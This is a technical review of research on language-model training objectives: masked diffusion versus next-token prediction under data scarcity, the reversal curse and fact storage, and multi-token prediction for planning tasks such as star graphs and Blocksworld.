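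## Does the objective change how much a model learns from limited text?

Masked diffusion models overtake ordinary next-token models when both are trained on a small amount of text for many passes. But a 2026 study found that this lead disappeared when the next-token models had stronger protection against memorising the text. Diffusion's advantage therefore seems to come mainly from randomly masking the training text, which also discourages memorising.

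### Why repeated text causes overfitting

An epoch is one pass through the training text. In the first epoch every text is new, so a model can predict it well only by using patterns learned from other texts. In later epochs the model can also lower its loss by memorizing how each text continues, which doesn't help it predict new texts. A model overfits when its loss on the training text keeps falling while its loss on held-out text rises.

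In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a next-token model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of web text for 100 epochs. Those 75 million tokens are about a fortieth of the amount recommended for a model of this size under a common rule of thumb. The held-out loss was lowest at epoch 16, at 4.015, and rose for the rest of the run.

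A next-token model trains on the same prediction problems in every epoch, because it always predicts each token from the same preceding tokens. Masked diffusion hides a new random set of tokens each time. With typical sequences of about 2,000 tokens, a model will almost never see the same set hidden twice. Many of the differences are trivial, though, because hiding one more "the" hardly changes the problem.

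Random masking also makes memorising less reliable. If a text contains a rare name, a model can learn to recognise the text by the name and recall what comes next, but this fails when the name is masked. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, prove a version of this argument for a simplified model of text in which each sequence has one part that identifies it and another that also helps predict new sequences. Ordinary training can reach a low loss by relying almost entirely on the identifying part, while masking pushes the model towards the other part.

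### The claim that diffusion overtakes

*Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) compared diffusion and autoregressive models trained on 25, 50 and 100 million unique tokens. With enough epochs, the diffusion models reached a lower held-out loss in all three cases.

Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, found the same pattern at a larger scale, using benchmark scores as well as loss. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on 96 billion tokens each and varied how many of those tokens were unique. With 0.5 billion unique tokens, the diffusion model overtook the next-token model during training. With more unique text, the crossover came later or did not happen before training ended. When all 96 billion tokens were unique, the next-token model finished ahead.

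They also trained models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 1 billion unique tokens for 96 epochs. The smallest diffusion model beat next-token models of every size. After they extended training to 480 epochs, a 1-billion-parameter diffusion model scored 56% on HellaSwag and 33% on MMLU, compared with 41% and 29% for next-token prediction. The HellaSwag result is more informative because random guessing would score 25% on either test, and both models scored close to that on MMLU.

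In their largest experiment, models with 1.7 billion parameters were trained on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs. The diffusion model took the lead on one programming test, MBPP, early in training, but on another, HumanEval, only near the end.

Diffusion models can overfit too. Ni and colleagues trained some for up to 1,000 epochs and found that overfitting began sooner with larger models and less text. They also estimate that diffusion models need over 100 times as much training computation as next-token models to reach their best performance.

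A model's held-out loss can rise without the model losing ability. Ni and colleagues followed a next-token model through 64 epochs on 1.5 billion tokens. After its held-out loss began to rise, the gap between the probabilities it gave to right and wrong answers on multiple-choice tests kept widening. They suggest that the model became overconfident about some passages, which raises the loss without changing which answer it rates most likely. But with enough repetition, test scores can also fall sharply.

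### Mixing the two objectives

*Dual-objective Language Models* tests whether one model can combine the fast learning of next-token prediction with diffusion's resistance to overfitting. The researchers trained 50 models with 470 million parameters, each on 32 billion tokens, counting repeats. A model trained for 128 passes over its text therefore saw only 250 million unique tokens.

Each training run used 256 processors, each assigned to either next-token prediction or diffusion. Both objectives trained the same network, which used causal attention for next-token prediction and bidirectional attention for diffusion. The number of processors assigned to each objective determined the mix.

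They tested the models on nine multiple-choice tasks and rescaled the scores so that guessing gives 0 and a perfect score is 100. These are the averages when the models read and scored the answers from left to right:

| Epochs | Unique tokens | Best share of next-token training | Best mix | Next-token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 billion | 63/64 | 26.9 | 26.1 |
| 32 | 1 billion | 3/4 | 23.9 | 22.0 |
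| 128 | 250 million | 1/8 | 19.1 | 9.4 |

The more often the text repeated, the more diffusion training helped. At 128 epochs, the model trained only on next-token prediction lost most of its score, while the best mix of the two objectives scored twice as high. The mix's lead at one epoch is small and could be due to chance, because the researchers tried several mixes and picked the best.

The mixed models also did better than pure diffusion models when the scoring let them see later words in the answer. They averaged 25.3 at 32 epochs and 23.0 at 128, compared with 21.4 and 21.0 for diffusion alone. Even without repetition, models that spent a small share of training on diffusion scored higher on this evaluation than models that spent all of it on diffusion. This fits the evidence that masked diffusion learns slowly, since next-token training can teach the shared network much of what it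 needs.

In a third evaluation, the mixed models processed each question with bidirectional attention and then scored the answer from left to right. This raised their averages by another 1.0 to 1.4 points, even though they had never been trained on this combination.

The best mixes limit how many times the model does next-token training on the same text. Next-token prediction made up an eighth of the best mix for 128 epochs, or 16 epochs, and three quarters of the best mix for 32 epochs, or 24. The researchers found that more than 32 epochs of next-token training led to overfitting and fewer than eight left the model undertrained. They recommend about 16 when text is scarce.

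The exact shares are uncertain because the training code gave the next-token loss twice its intended weight. The researchers later corrected this error in the paper but not in the trained models. More importantly, every model used the same standard protection against overfitting, so the collapse at 128 epochs could result from that setting as much as from the objective.

### Stronger regularisation

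Regularisation is any change to training that discourages memorising. One common method, weight decay, shrinks the model's parameters slightly at every step, so parameters stay large only if this continues to reduce the loss. Developers often set its strength to 0.1, and the 2025 comparisons used this value for both objectives.

Xu and colleagues tested whether that was enough. They trained models on 100 million unique tokens, first with the usual weight decay and then with much more. For the next-token models they searched for the best combination of weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs, and the best weight decay was 8 to 16 times the usual value. They gave the diffusion models the same weight decay without searching for better settings. The held-out losses were as follows:

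| Parameters | Diffusion, usual | Next-token, usual | Diffusion, strong | Next-token, strong | Next-token, strong, with masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 million | 3.65 | 3.95 | 3.58 | 3.47 | 3.47 |
| 257 million | 3.60 | 3.88 | 3.48 | 3.42 | 3.40 |
| 664 million | 3.68 | 3.82 | 3.39 | 3.37 | 3.33 |

With the usual weight decay, diffusion's loss was 0.14 to 0.30 nats lower than next-token prediction's, but next-token prediction had the lower loss at every size when weight decay was strong.

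This doesn't prove that next-token prediction was better. The diffusion losses are upper bounds, and when Turok and colleagues scored a different diffusion model exactly, its loss fell by 0.07 nats. The same correction here would put diffusion slightly ahead at the two larger sizes. Tuning the settings separately for diffusion might also have improved its results. Xu and colleagues call the losses comparable, which seems right. But the next-token models trained for only 16 or 32 epochs, while the diffusion protocol used 500 or 800.

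*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) had already reached a similar conclusion. It attributes diffusion models' data efficiency mainly to hiding input tokens rather than to the diffusion objective, and reports that next-token models can match or exceed that efficiency with enough regularisation. The methods that worked included weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

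Ni and colleagues had tried to rule out this explanation. They trained next-token models with between 10% and 90% of the input tokens hidden, and in separate runs applied dropout at the same range of rates. Both methods helped, but neither closed the gap in benchmark scores. They concluded that diffusion also benefits from predicting in any order and from using more computation. But these tests added noise without the much stronger weight decay that made the largest difference for Xu and colleagues.

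The disagreement isn't fully settled, because Xu and colleagues compared the two objectives by held-out loss, while Ni and colleagues relied more on benchmarks. These measures can move in different directions, as they did in the 64-epoch run. The most useful next experiment would repeat Ni and colleagues' benchmark comparison with strongly regularised next-token models.

### The effect of noise on next-token models

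The last column of the table separates the effect of noise from the rest of the diffusion objective. Xu and colleagues trained next-token models on each text twice in every step, once intact and once with up to half of its tokens hidden. The models still used causal attention and predicted the next token, so they were not trained to predict tokens out of order.

Masking lowered the loss for every model size and random seed tested. The average improvement grew from 0.006 nats at 72 million parameters to 0.03 at 1.4 billion. Masking helped most where the preceding text was unusual, for example after a rare name or a mixture of scripts, as one would expect if it made the models less dependent on distinctive details.

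The improvement from masking is small. At 257 million parameters, strong weight decay and better-tuned settings lowered the next-token loss by 0.46 nats, and masking lowered it by another 0.02. Xu and colleagues estimate that masking helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Ni and colleagues report that a diffusion model trained on 0.5 billion unique tokens matched a next-token model trained on 1.5 billion. The two estimates use different measures, but the contrast suggests that much of the diffusion model's threefold advantage came from weak regularisation of the next-token model.

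The masked models also did better on six of eight benchmark measures. The largest gain was ten points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. This is weak evidence of better understanding because the model without masking scored 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Chen and colleagues tested other ways to vary the training problems for their 150-million-parameter model:

| Change to next-token training | Lowest held-out loss | Epoch |
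|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of the input tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of the input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the texts | 3.910 | 32 |
| Move the middle of half of the texts to the end | 3.947 | 16 |
| Predict one to five tokens ahead, usually one | 3.870 | 60 |
| Predict one to five tokens ahead, each equally often | 4.016 | 32 |
| Replace 5%, reverse half, and predict one to five ahead, usually one | 3.805 | 68 |

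Other ways of altering the text seem to help at least as much as masks. Random replacements worked better, perhaps because the model had to identify which words were wrong, and reversing half of the texts worked equally well. Combining methods did not always help, however. Replacing 15% of the tokens while also training the model to predict further ahead gave a loss of 3.995, hardly better than ordinary training. Chen and colleagues think the wrong words destroyed the nearby context needed to predict more distant words.

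Reversing a text or changing which token the model must predict is a small change of objective, so these experiments don't fully separate the effects of the objective from those of noise. They also used weight decay of only 0.033, so strong weight decay might have provided much of the same benefit. The benchmark scores are too close to chance to resolve the question, since the ordinary model averaged 41.0% and the best one 43.3% on tests where guessing would give about 40%.

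### Learning efficiency and limits on learning

Learning more from the same text is a difference in efficiency. To show that next-token prediction limits what a model can understand, critics would need to find something that a next-token model fails to learn even with plenty of text and good training. Ni and colleagues' results are evidence against such a limit. Their next-token model caught up with the diffusion model when it had three times as much unique text, and did better when text was plentiful.

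Efficiency can still determine what a model learns in practice. Some languages have little written text, and hospitals can't produce more clinical records on demand. A developer with limited text has good reason to try diffusion or a mixed objective, but stronger weight decay is worth trying first because it is simpler and needs far less computation.

Facts stated in only one direction are a better test of whether the objective limits learning, because repeating them gives a next-token model no practice in the other direction.

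## Does predicting words in both directions let a model use facts in both directions?

Next-token models can rarely answer questions about a fact in the opposite direction from the one in their training text, but models trained to restore hidden words often can. These models seem to store each direction separately, though, so their success is weak evidence that they have a single concept of the fact.

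### The 2023 experiments

Berglund and colleagues studied the reversal curse using invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". A next-token model trained on this sentence can learn to produce the title when given Barrington's name, but not her name when given the title.

The researchers trained GPT-3 on 30 facts that began with a name and 30 that began with a description, each with 30 paraphrases in the same order. The largest model failed to recall either kind in reverse order. It gave the right description 50.0% of the time when the name had come first in training, but only 0.1% of the time when the description had. For facts that began with the name, the correct name was no more probable than a random name from the training data, so there was no sign that the model had partly learned the reverse.

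The training data also included other invented facts in both orders, which could have taught the model that such statements are reversible. This didn't help, and neither did larger models or over ten times as many training examples.

The effect is weaker for real facts. GPT-4 correctly named a celebrity's parent in 79% of questions, but when given those parents, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Web pages usually mention Tom Cruise's mother in text about him, so the model may have seen few examples that go from parent to celebrity. Golovneva and colleagues argue that even training on the entire internet would not fix this problem, because most facts appear rarely.

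### The factorization curse

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, explain the failure by looking at which tokens a model learns to predict from which. Suppose the Barrington sentence had only three tokens: "Barrington", "directed" and "Journey". The next-token loss would be:

−log p(Barrington) − log p(directed | Barrington) − log p(Journey | Barrington, directed)

The model predicts "Barrington" in the first term, before it has seen anything else, and can already see the name in the other two. No term rewards the model for producing "Barrington" when it sees "Journey", as the reverse question requires. An ideal model's probabilities would imply the answer by the chain rule, but a real model can reach a very low loss on this sentence without being able to produce the name from the title.

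Masked training sometimes hides the director's name and leaves the rest of the sentence visible. The loss is then −log p(Barrington | directed, Journey), which trains the model to predict the director from the film.

A factorization is a way of splitting the probability of a text into one prediction per token, in some order. Kitouni and colleagues say a model has the factorization curse if it gives the same text different probabilities in different orders. The reversal curse is one example. Another would be a model that has memorised a database of football players in which each name comes before the player's details. It might describe any player correctly but invent names when asked for players with a certain nationality and position.

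To test this account, they trained models on pairs of short token sequences and on some questions about them, then asked new questions in both directions. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Training | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 100 | 0 |
| Next-token prediction, with each text also reversed token by token | 100 | 0 |
| Masking at a fixed rate | 21 | 22 |
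| Masking at every rate from 0 to 100% | 100 | 100 |

Reversing the tokens failed because it also reversed the order within each answer, so the model would learn to produce "Barrington Daphne" instead of "Daphne Barrington". Reversing the text while keeping each answer intact, as Golovneva and colleagues do, solved the task with next-token prediction.

Masking at a fixed rate failed for a related reason. If training rarely hides a whole name, the model can restore "Barrington" from "Daphne" without learning how the name connects to the film. Masked diffusion masks text at every rate, so training also includes cases where the whole name is hidden. The models in the table had different architectures, but Kitouni and colleagues report consistent results when they used one architecture for every objective. This makes it more likely that the objective caused the difference.

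A model could do well on this task by wrongly assuming that every relation works both ways. "Alice likes Bob" doesn't imply "Bob likes Alice", for example. In a second task, a model that made this mistake would confuse the item before a given one with the item after it. The model trained at every masking rate answered all the questions correctly in both directions. A next-token model trained on reversed texts made the mistake 44% of the time, unless a marker showed which texts were reversed.

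The advantage was smaller on more realistic data. With biographies of 10,000 invented people, a model trained with variable-rate masking recovered the full name from a birth date 68% of the time, compared with 0% for next-token prediction, but it needed many times more epochs to learn this than to learn the forward direction. On questions about Wikipedia passages, the masked model scored 7.9% backward and 11% forward, while a next-token model of the same size scored 4.3% and 14%. The masked model's two scores were closer together, but neither model had learned the passages well.

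### Why the position of the hidden word matters

This explanation has a gap. When masking hides the name in the Barrington sentence, the missing word comes before the film's title, but when someone asks who directed the film, it comes after the title. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, point out that practice at the first task doesn't guarantee success at the second.

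They analyse a masked diffusion model with a single attention layer. Its score for a possible answer A is:

Σ αₖ Y(A, xₖ), summed over every token xₖ in the input

Here αₖ is the share of attention that the masked position gives to the token xₖ, and Y(A, xₖ) is how strongly that token supports the answer A. Restoring the hidden name increases Y(Barrington, Journey). Most modern language models use a token's position only to calculate attention, so Y(Barrington, Journey) is the same whether the title comes before or after the mask. The model can therefore answer the reverse question if the masked position still gives enough attention to the title.

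Next-token training increases Y(Journey, Barrington) instead. This is a different number, and the reverse question doesn't use it.

Jeon and colleagues prove that the attention scores for the title in the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together. The proof depends on a statistical assumption, which they acknowledge they haven't shown to hold for practical models. It also doesn't explain how a model learns which relations are reversible.

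Their experiments support the main idea. They trained one-layer models on sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital, then tested whether the models could produce the lowercase letter after the capital. With sequences of ten tokens, the masked diffusion model was right 43.1% of the time, and the next-token model was never right. They then changed only how the diffusion model encoded positions. Accuracy fell to 11.5% with a method that makes Y depend on position, and rose to 99.8% with one that makes the attention scores in the two arrangements perfectly correlated. So the masked objective makes reversal possible, but how often the model succeeds can depend heavily on its architecture.

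Jeon and colleagues also fine-tuned existing models on facts stated in one direction. On T-REx, a collection of facts about named entities, LLaDA-8B scored 92.3% in the trained direction and 81.5% in reverse, while the next-token model Qwen2.5 7B scored 89.8% and 2.3%. Dream, a diffusion model converted from a next-token model, scored only 35.0% in reverse. They suggest that Dream may retain some left-to-right bias from its earlier training. But Dream did slightly better than LLaDA at reversing facts about parents and children, so this explanation is uncertain.

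### LLaDA and Chinese poems

Nie and colleagues tested LLaDA on facts it had met in ordinary training. They took 496 pairs of lines from famous Chinese poems and had models supply either the next line or the previous one, with no fine-tuning for the task:

| Model | Next line | Previous line |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75.9 | 38.0 |
| LLaDA 8B | 48.8 | 42.4 |

LLaDA's scores in the two directions were much closer than those of the other two models, but mainly because it was so much worse at supplying the next line. It supplied the previous line correctly for about 22 more poems than Qwen2.5. If the two models' mistakes were independent, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in six. LLaDA's eight-point lead over GPT-4o on previous lines is harder to attribute to chance, and is more impressive because GPT-4o had probably learned more of the poems.

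The next-token models also recalled over a third of the previous lines, far more than the near-zero scores for invented facts. Essays about famous poems may quote lines out of order, which would give a next-token model some training in the reverse direction. The models also had different training data, so the poem test is weaker evidence about the objective than the controlled experiments.

### How the models store a reversed fact

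None of these accuracy scores can show whether a model that answers both questions has one representation of the fact or two. Coda-Forno and colleagues investigated this in April 2026, using four sets of facts:

- Simple Reversal has 1,000 artificial entities and 20 relations. Each fact is three tokens long.
- Nonsense Entities has comparisons between made-up things, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon".
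- Fictional Celebrity uses Berglund and colleagues' invented people.
- Semantic Structure has a hierarchy of 110 categories with invented names, such as "gruds" as a type of "abmes".

The researchers trained models on many facts in both directions and on the other facts in only one, then tested the models on the missing reversals. They use "source" for the entity that answers a reversed question. In the Barrington sentence, the source is Barrington and the target is the film.

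They compared ordinary next-token prediction with masked language modeling and a third method, decoder-only masking, in which the model reads a copy of the text with some words hidden, then learns to predict the intact text from left to right. If "Barrington" is hidden in the copy, the model has still seen the film's title there before it has to predict the name. This is still next-token prediction with causal attention, but the extra copy changes what the model can see before each prediction.

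Next-token prediction alone scored close to zero on all four sets, and both masking methods did better. The researchers then repeated the masked training on three of the sets without ever hiding the source:

| Facts | Masked language modeling | Decoder-only masking | Either method, source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
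| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The last column shows that the model must be trained to produce the source; seeing words on both sides isn't enough. The differences between the two masking methods are harder to interpret because, on the language-based sets, the masked model was BERT-Large (340 million parameters) and the decoder-only model was Gemma 3 (4 billion).

On Simple Reversal, the researchers also varied which parts of each fact they hid. Decoder-only masking had some success in every version that sometimes hid the source. Masked language modeling was unreliable when they hid only the source, and it worked consistently only when they hid both the source and the target. This supports Jeon and colleagues' view that training a model to restore a name in one position may not teach it to restore the name in another.

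In a further test, the researchers trained a masked model on forward facts without ever hiding the target, then asked it to complete those same facts. It scored 0%, because it had used the target only as a clue to other words and had never learned to produce it.

The researchers looked for a shared representation by comparing the activations from which the models produced their answers to forward and reverse questions. They used cosine distance, which measures how much two vectors differ in direction. For both masking methods, the activations for a fact and its reverse were far apart. This is limited evidence for separate storage, because one activation leads to "Journey" and the other to "Barrington", so they might differ even if the model drew both answers from the same stored fact.

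The two activation vectors could also be far apart but differ in a consistent way. In some models, for example, the difference between the vectors for "king" and "man" is close to the difference between those for "queen" and "woman". Coda-Forno and colleagues subtracted the vector for each reversed fact from the vector for the original, and trained a probe to distinguish these differences from the differences between the vectors for two separate facts. If facts differed from their reversals in a consistent way, the probe should have been able to do this.

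With decoder-only masking, the probe couldn't distinguish reversals from pairs of unrelated facts. With masked language modeling, it mainly confused reversals with pairs of facts about the same source. The researchers conclude that masked language modeling organises facts more strongly by entity, but their distance measurements suggest the opposite, since facts about the same source were closer together under decoder-only masking. It is therefore unclear how the two methods differ. The probe could detect only linear patterns, so the two directions could still be linked in a nonlinear way.

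Kitouni and colleagues were more optimistic about their own models. When they plotted the representations in two dimensions, entities formed a more regular pattern after training with variable-rate masking than after next-token training. But that pattern doesn't establish that a model uses one stored fact to answer both questions.

### Changing one direction of a fact

Editing a model's stored facts is a more direct test, because if both directions use the same stored fact, one edit should change the model's answers in both. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) tried this with LLaDA and Dream in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*.

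They first located where LLaDA looks up a fact. They hid both the subject and the object, so the model could no longer give the answer. Then they restored some internal activations from a run in which the subject was visible. Restoring the activations in the first nine layers brought back about 94% of the probability the answer had lost. In the first layer, attention adds the wording of the relation to the representation of whichever entity is visible. The next few layers use this combination to retrieve the answer. The lookup therefore depends on the entity, the wording and the direction of the question.

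Existing editing methods that change only the forward direction left answers to reversed questions unchanged. When Guo and colleagues also wrote a separate value for the reverse direction, accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2% for LLaDA and from 20.3% to 83.6% for Dream. These results are better evidence than distances between activations that the two directions are stored separately, because they show that one direction can change without the other.

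This is consistent with Jeon and colleagues' theory, even though the theory relies on shared storage. The model can use the same stored link from "Journey" to "Barrington" whether the name comes before or after the title, but it stores the link from "Barrington" to "Journey" as a separate number.

### Does separate storage count as knowing the fact?

How a model stores a fact arguably doesn't matter if it can answer both questions. Coda-Forno and colleagues partly accept this, and say that whether the two directions have separate memories could be seen as "an implementation debate". After training on "femp are more dangerous than glon", their successful models never completed "glon are more dangerous than" with "femp", so they had learned more than that the two names go together.

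Human memory also depends on direction. Berglund and colleagues mention that people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards, but say they know of no human effect as extreme as the reversal curse. If knowing a fact required a single memory that worked equally well in both directions, people might know fewer facts than we usually think.

This reply seems right about recall. A masked model that learns the Barrington sentence and can then name both the film and its director knows that fact in any ordinary sense. But separate storage can affect what the model does. After a forward-only edit, a model might name a new film when asked what Barrington directed, but fail to name Barrington when asked who directed that film. We would expect someone who understood the correction to answer both questions correctly.

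Editing weights is an unusual way to correct a model. Masked training on a corrected sentence would normally update both directions, but only by giving the model practice in both. When Coda-Forno and colleagues removed the practice in one direction, the ability to answer in that direction disappeared. There isn't yet clear evidence that masking teaches models that the two statements express the same fact.

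## Does predicting further ahead teach a model to plan?

Training a model to predict several tokens ahead can teach it to solve small planning puzzles on which models trained on next-token prediction do no better than guessing. On ordinary text, the gains are small and inconsistent. A next-token model can avoid much of the difficulty by writing out its reasoning before it answers.

### A star graph by hand

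In Bachmann and Nagarajan's star-graph task, a model must find the path from a centre to a goal. Suppose the centre is 5, the goal is 6, and two paths lead out from the centre, 5 → 2 → 8 → 1 and 5 → 7 → 3 → 6. The question lists the six connections in random order, then the centre and the goal. The right answer is 5, 7, 3, 6.

Teacher forcing always supplies the true earlier tokens, so after the 5 the model has three separate problems to learn:

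1. Given the question and 5, predict 7. Connections lead from 5 to both 2 and 7, so the model has to work out which of them leads to 6.
2. Given the question and 5, 7, predict 3. Only one connection starts at 7, so the model can look it up.
3. Given the question and 5, 7, 3, predict 6. Again one lookup is enough.

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's cues. A model that uses the cheat and guesses the first step has a loss of 0.693 on the first of these tokens and almost zero on the other two. When it writes its own answer, it starts with 2 half the time and then follows the connections to 1, the wrong end.

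To choose the first step correctly, the model must work backwards from 6 to 3 and from 3 to 7. This is the only step that needs planning, and learning just one of the two lookups doesn't lower the loss on it, because a model that knows only that 3 comes before 6 has no reason to prefer 7 to 2.

The failure occurs even with only two paths to choose from. Frydenlund (2024) notes in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* that a fine-tuned GPT-2 and a smaller GPT-2 trained from scratch did no better than chance in this case.

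### Parallel and sequential heads

Multi-token prediction trains a model to predict later tokens as well as the next one. *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known version. Most of the network is a shared trunk that computes one representation of the text so far. Several heads, each a transformer layer, use that representation in parallel. One predicts the next token, another the one after it, and so on. The researchers removed one layer from the trunk for each head they added, to keep the number of parameters equal.

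In the small graph, the second head has to predict 3 when the answer so far is only 5. It can't look up what follows 7 because it hasn't received the 7. But it can find 3 by taking one step back from the goal, which is the first of the two steps needed to choose 7.

The developers of DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, arranged the heads in sequence instead. As Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2026) describe in *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling*, each head after the first receives the previous head's output together with the true token at the previous position. The second head can therefore base its prediction on the actual next token. Parallel heads can't do this, so they would miss that "hot" goes with "tea". In a star graph, however, the true next token makes the cheat possible, because a sequential second head receives the 7 and can look up the 3.

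Zuhri and colleagues trained small models with each design on 300,000 star graphs. These are the percentages of new graphs that the models solved:

| Training | 3 paths, length 3 | 3 paths, length 5 | 5 paths, length 3 | 5 paths, length 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 33.8 | 32.5 | 19.5 | 0.1 |
| Two parallel heads | 100 | 59.0 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| Four parallel heads | 100 | 100 | 100 | 19.5 |
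| Two sequential heads | 100 | 32.5 | 100 | 19.2 |
| Four sequential heads | 100 | 33.6 | 100 | 19.3 |
| Token-order prediction | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Four parallel heads solved every graph with three longer paths, while the sequential heads still did no better than chance. This would be expected if the true next token brought back the cheat. But the sequential heads solved the shorter graphs, so the cheat can't be the whole explanation.

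The models that scored 0.1% failed differently, because they hadn't even learned to follow a path. A model that guessed the first step and then followed the connections would solve 20% of graphs with five paths.

### Better learning or faster writing?

After training, developers can remove the extra heads and use the model as an ordinary next-token model. Any improvement must then come from what the trunk learned. They can also keep the heads to generate text faster. The extra heads draft the next few tokens, the model checks the whole draft in one run, and the program keeps the tokens before the first one that the next-token head would not have chosen. Gloeckle and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model wrote code three times as fast this way. The speedup is not evidence that the model plans better, because the tokens it keeps are the ones the next-token head would have chosen anyway.

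A model can have one of these benefits without the other. Among Zuhri and colleagues' largest models, those with sequential heads accepted the most drafted tokens, about three per run on encyclopedia text, compared with 2.4 for parallel heads. But after further training on maths, the model with sequential heads solved 7.5% of the school problems in GSM8K, while the next-token model solved 53.5%. The researchers suspect overfitting, so the low score may be weak evidence about the design in general.

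This makes large developers' adoption of multi-token prediction hard to interpret. Zuhri and colleagues describe DeepSeek-V3's heads as a way to generate text faster, while Gerontopoulos, Gidaris and Komodakis (2025), in *Multi-Token Prediction Needs Registers*, describe them as mainly a way to improve learning.

Gloeckle and colleagues found their strongest evidence for better learning in programming. Their 13-billion-parameter model, trained to predict several tokens at once, solved 17% more problems on MBPP and 12% more on HumanEval than a matching next-token model. The smallest models did worse when trained to predict extra tokens. At 7 billion parameters, predicting four tokens raised the MBPP score from 30.0% to 33.8%, but predicting eight raised it to only 30.7%. With five times as much training, the gain from predicting four tokens shrank to 2.4 points on MBPP and disappeared on HumanEval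 when the model had one attempt per problem.

The results on ordinary language were weaker. Predicting two tokens made no difference to multiple-choice scores, and predicting four lowered them. Summaries improved slightly. On GSM8K, the two-token model beat the next-token model after 200 billion tokens of training but did worse after 500 billion. The advantage would probably have lasted if next-token prediction seriously limited planning in maths.

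### How a small transformer learns to work backwards

*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, April 2026) gives the most detailed account of why the extra heads help on star graphs. The researchers first repeated the experiment with two paths of five nodes. Next-token models stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they had, while models trained to predict just one extra token reached 100% with half a million training examples. All the models wrote their answers one token at a time with the ordinary next-token head.

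The researchers then studied a simplified transformer with two layers. One of their examples is the question 3, 7, 6, 0, 7, 2, 3, 6, 0, 3. The first eight numbers are the connections 3 → 7, 6 → 0, 7 → 2 and 3 → 6, and the last two are the goal, 0, and the start, 3. The model must answer 6 and then 0. After two-token training, it finds the 6 as follows:

1. In the first layer, the last position attends to the position before it and picks up the goal, 0. The 0 in the connection 6 → 0 does the same and picks up the 6.
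2. In the second layer, the last position uses the goal to find the matching 0 in the list of connections, and reads off the 6 stored there.

A next-token model of the same size could do this too, but Huang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training leads it away from the solution. In a next-token model, the first layer affects the loss only through the second. Before the second layer has learned anything, it spreads its attention evenly over all ten positions. At that stage, training lowers the loss by making the first layer attend to positions where the answer, 6, might be. The position just before the end always holds the goal rather than the 6, so the first layer learns to attend to it less.

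The extra head solves this problem because it learns directly from the first layer. It predicts the token two places ahead, which in this graph is the goal. The goal is always just before the end, so the first layer quickly learns to attend there. The next-token loss can then teach the second layer to match the goal with the right connection. Huang and colleagues call this gradient decoupling, because the first layer no longer depends on an untrained second layer for its training signal.

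The proof relies on a convenient setup in which the question puts the goal immediately before the start and the extra head uses only the first layer's output. In Gloeckle and colleagues' design, every head uses the output of the whole trunk. The proof also doesn't extend to sequential heads. However, Huang and colleagues found the same attention patterns in an ordinary eight-layer transformer trained on graphs with five paths, which suggests that the mechanism isn't peculiar to the simplified model.

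They also tested whether the extra heads help only by preventing the cheat. In their binary-tree task, every node before the goal branches in two, so the previous node never determines the next one. On this task, next-token models improved with more data and parameters, though multi-token models still did better in most settings. The next-token models probably improved because the tree contains easy choices as well as hard ones. The last choice before the goal requires looking back only a short way, so a model can learn that first and build on it. The star graph has a single hard choice and no easier version of it to learn first.

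The benefit varied greatly on two other puzzles, both of which required the model to work out the solution before writing the first token. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Its accuracy rose from 60.3% with next-token prediction to 64.9% when it predicted seven tokens. In 3-SAT, the model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that every clause holds. Its accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

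### Blocksworld

Blocksworld is a classic planning problem in which a program must find a sequence of moves that rearranges some blocks. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, treated it as path-finding on a fixed graph. These are the percentages of correct paths for different amounts of training data:

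| Training paths of each length | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction | 45.6 | 62.7 | 70.2 | 74.9 | 77.9 |
| Two tokens, parallel heads | 42.4 | 60.4 | 68.2 | 72.3 | 76.3 |
| Two tokens, sequential heads | 51.3 | 66.6 | 74.0 | 78.4 | 80.2 |
| Two tokens, enhanced version | 52.8 | 68.6 | 73.7 | 79.0 | 85.7 |

The enhanced version leads next-token prediction by 4 to 8 points, but it adds more than a second prediction. In a technique the researchers call next-token injection, the part of the network that predicts the second token also receives the true next token during training. That part then processes this information with six transformer layers of its own. Plain parallel heads did worse than next-token prediction at every size, so predicting further ahead was not enough by itself to produce the gain.

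The extra layers also add computation during training that the next-token model didn't have. The researchers found that making the main network deeper helped only slightly on a separate graph task, so size alone is less likely to explain the result.

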